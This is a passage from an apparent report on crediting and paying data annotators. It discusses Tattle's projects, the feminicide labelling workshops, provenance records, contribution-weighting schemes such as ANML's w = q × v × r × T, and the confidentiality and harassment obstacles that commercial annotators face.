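Hourly pay suited the way the prompts were written. Some groups spent much of their time discussing reported crimes and stereotypes. In later sessions, other contributors and Tattle's staff turned those discussions into prompts. A score for each prompt would have credited whoever typed it. Contributors also questioned the project's categories and argued that it should focus on sexual violence rather than "sex-related crimes".

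Most contributors Chandhiramowuli and her co-authors interviewed were satisfied with the pay and cared more about the project's aims. An assistant professor described the money as "like a gift or a prize", but acknowledged that people in a different financial position might not see it that way. The interviews are weak evidence that pay matters little, because most interviewees had accepted Tattle's terms. A writer and policy consultant who had worked on an earlier project turned this one down because they expected more money. Tattle concluded that funders would consider its approach too expensive for larger datasets.

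Recognition could include a say in how others use the data. Tattle considered whether contributors to its list of abusive terms in Indian languages should receive royalties if social media platforms paid for the list, and whether contributors could refuse particular uses. Most contributors thought Tattle should make these decisions. They leaned towards letting platforms have the data for free if that might reduce abuse, although one pressed for more control over the licence.

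For *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), Gao, Cruxên and colleagues invited activists and journalists to label news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. In all, 79 people from 35 countries took part. The first workshop was unpaid, partly because 113 people had registered and the researchers' institutions would have struggled to pay them all. In later workshops, participants received $60, or $100 if they led a discussion group.

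After the workshops, 28 people continued to label articles on their own. The researchers debated whether to measure their contributions by the number of articles or by time spent, and whether any measure would be fair when the material was harder on some people than on others. They settled on $40 for everyone, plus $50 to $150 for those who labelled at least five articles. Someone who labelled 60 articles would earn at most $190, or about $3 an article, while someone who labelled one would earn $40.

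In a feedback survey, participants asked for training, mentorship and public recognition as well as money. Gao and colleagues thanked them by name in the paper, in roughly alphabetical order and without saying how much each person had labelled. They identified quoted participants only by code number, so readers could see who took part but not who had said what.

### Records of origin

To credit people for their part in a particular model, a developer has to know whose data went into it. A record of origin, also called provenance, is information attached to a piece of data about who made it, when and on what terms.

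Suppose Amina submits a preference judgement. The vendor stores it with her contributor number, the date and the version of the instructions she followed. That number has to stay with the judgement when the vendor merges her work with other people's, and when the developer deletes duplicates and discards ties. Before training, the developer saves a list of the judgements it is using, and afterwards it attaches the list to the finished model. It can then state, for example, that 4,000 of Amina's judgements helped to train that model. If the vendor or the developer drops the contributor numbers, no one can tell from the model's weights whose work it was.

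Records like these can also cover work that never enters the training data, such as the human-checked examples that guided the AI labelling in the Skywork-Reward-V2 project. Recording which examples guided each label would show what the people who checked them contributed.

Humanity's Last Exam used its records of authorship for quality control as well as credit. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organisers stored the contributor's name and institution with every question and could consult the author when readers reported errors. In an earlier audit, they also treated a low acceptance rate among an author's other submissions as a warning sign, so the records could count against a contributor.

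Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, go further and use records of origin to decide how much weight each example gets in training. In their simplest version, the weight is

w = q × v × r × T

All four factors lie between 0 and 1. The first, q, measures how closely an example's gradient agrees with those of similar examples. The others measure how well someone has verified the data (v), the contributor's track record (r) and how recent the data is (T). Under the suggested values, peer-reviewed data from a top contributor might get 0.85 for verification and 0.92 for reputation, for a product of 0.78. If a newcomer submitted the same data without any outside check, she might get 0.25 and 0.4, for a product of 0.1. The model would learn the same thing from either copy, but hers would have about an eighth of the weight. Zahn and colleagues recommend a minimum reputation of 0.4 for a person's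 first ten contributions, but this would not raise her weight because her reputation score is already 0.4.

Zahn and colleagues also distinguish their weights, which identify who supplied good data, from Shapley values, which identify whose data mattered to the final model. A lawyer's careful rubric for a task the model already handles is good data that doesn't matter, while a hasty judgement can matter a great deal if it is the only one on its topic. They think fair payment needs both kinds of information. Credit is closer to the first kind, because readers of an acknowledgement expect to learn who did good work, not how much each person's work changed the result.

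A record helps only if someone checks it. In one test by Zahn and colleagues on a small wine dataset, 30% of the contributors submitted wrong labels. A method that blended gradients with credentials had an error rate of 2.2% when the dishonest contributors had poor credentials, and 20.5% when they faked good ones. A version that ignored credentials that conflicted with the gradients kept the error to 9.3%. The researchers simulated all the credentials and trained only small networks, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

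### Ranking credit by valuation scores

Humanity's Last Exam promised in its call for questions to order contributors' names by the number of questions accepted. A developer could instead order names by contribution scores, which would reward people for the value of their work rather than its quantity. Ranking names also avoids a difficulty with setting wages, because the developer doesn't have to convert points of accuracy into dollars.

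However, rankings can shift when the developer retrains the model, as they did in Wang and Jia's experiment with photographs, and a published author list can't change every time. A public ranking would also make a bad score more damaging, because future employers could see it. In the example of the ten annotators, the three who honestly prefer long answers would come last, below someone who clicked at random.

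Ranking would also give up the main advantage of credit, which is that people can share it without any of them getting less. Nobody can move up a ranked list unless someone else moves down, so Tattle's contributors would have had reason to keep a good idea to themselves until they could type it in under their own names.

Readers would learn more from a statement of what each person did than from a rank. A list could record that one contributor wrote 300 questions in Hausa, another checked translations and a third led discussions. The separate headings in Phan and colleagues' author list are a simple version of this. Scores could still help a developer find work that deserves special mention, as long as a person then reads it.

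### Obstacles for commercial annotators

All these projects published papers about their work, and their organisers had reason to want contributors named publicly, whereas a company that buys private training data usually has reason to keep the work secret. Scale AI works in both settings. It helped organise an exam that names nearly 1,000 question writers, and it owns Outlier, where annotators work on clients' projects.

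Confidentiality agreements can stop annotators from describing their work to a future employer, as some of the US workers interviewed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity complained. If the vendor does not say who the client is, an annotator can't name the model she helped train, even when her contract would allow it. The vendor could at least give her a signed statement of the kind of work she did, the dates and the quality checks she passed, without mentioning the client or the content. This private reference would not credit her publicly, but it would help her find her next job.

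Some annotators would not want public credit. A person who labels hate speech or compares answers about politics could face harassment if others learned which judgements were hers. A developer can reduce this risk by storing code numbers with the data, keeping the list of names elsewhere, and publishing only the names of those who agree. Gao and colleagues' acknowledgements list a few people by a single name, so contributors don't always have to give a full one.

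Annotators could also build a reputation under a pseudonym. But a reputation earned on one platform is of little use on another unless the first platform confirms whose it is. The platform would also have to check that each pseudonym belongs to a different person, or someone with several accounts could collect credit several times.

The greatest danger is that credit will replace pay, since it costs the organiser almost nothing. Gao and colleagues did not rely on goodwill alone, because only some people can afford to work for free. They also worried about encouraging a culture of self-sacrifice among activists, particularly women who already carry other burdens. Being named in a paper is worth most to people whose employers count publications, and much less to someone who labels data for a living. A vendor should therefore set the wage in the contract before offering credit, and pay it whether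 or not the annotator agrees to be named.
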